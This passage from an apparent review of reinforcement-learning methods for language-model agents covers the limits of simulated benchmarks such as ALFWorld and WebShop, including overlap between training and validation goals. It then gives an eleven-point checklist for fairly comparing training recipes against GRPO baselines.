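The largest agents trained in these studies have about 32 billion parameters, and most have 8 billion or fewer. Gains from step credit may shrink as models improve. One advantage of DM-PRM is that it gives a signal when every attempt in a group fails, which would happen less often on these tasks with a stronger model. A stronger model would also have less room to improve. Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters reaches 93.8% on ALFWorld with plain GRPO, so no method can beat that by more than about six points.

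ALFWorld, WebShop, FrozenLake and MiniWoB are all simulations, so they need little compute and are easy to reset. The WebShop version in the widely used GiGPO code has 1,000 products, compared with 1.18 million in the full benchmark, and about 91% of its validation goals also occur in training. Fewer results, such as those for RTMC and STAMP, come from real software repair and live web research, and the gains there are often only a few points.

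### A checklist for reading or running a comparison

1. Write down everything that differs between the two recipes, including prompts, observations, learning rates and outside models. The result applies to the whole list.
2. Find the number of test episodes and work out the margin. If the agents played the same episodes, use a paired test that keeps attempts at the same task together.
3. Find out what the ± sign measures. Treat repeated tests of one trained model as a single training run.
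4. Look for at least three training runs per method and read their separate scores. If the ranges overlap, be cautious about the ranking.
5. Check that the baseline ran in the same code and compare its score with those in other papers. An unusually weak baseline can explain a large gain.
6. Ask how many settings the researchers tried for each method, and whether they chose among them on the test tasks.
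7. Match the resource that is actually scarce, whether that is rollouts, tokens, hours or money, and count the cost of judges and teachers.
8. Give the baseline the same outside help in another form, or run the new method with its credits shuffled.
9. Read the results for each task and model size before the average, and check whether any test tasks also occur in training.
10. For a claim about better actions, ask for a test in matched states. For a claim about efficiency, ask for results at several turn limits.
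11. Before adopting a method, run it against a tuned GRPO baseline on a sample of the tasks the agent will actually face.
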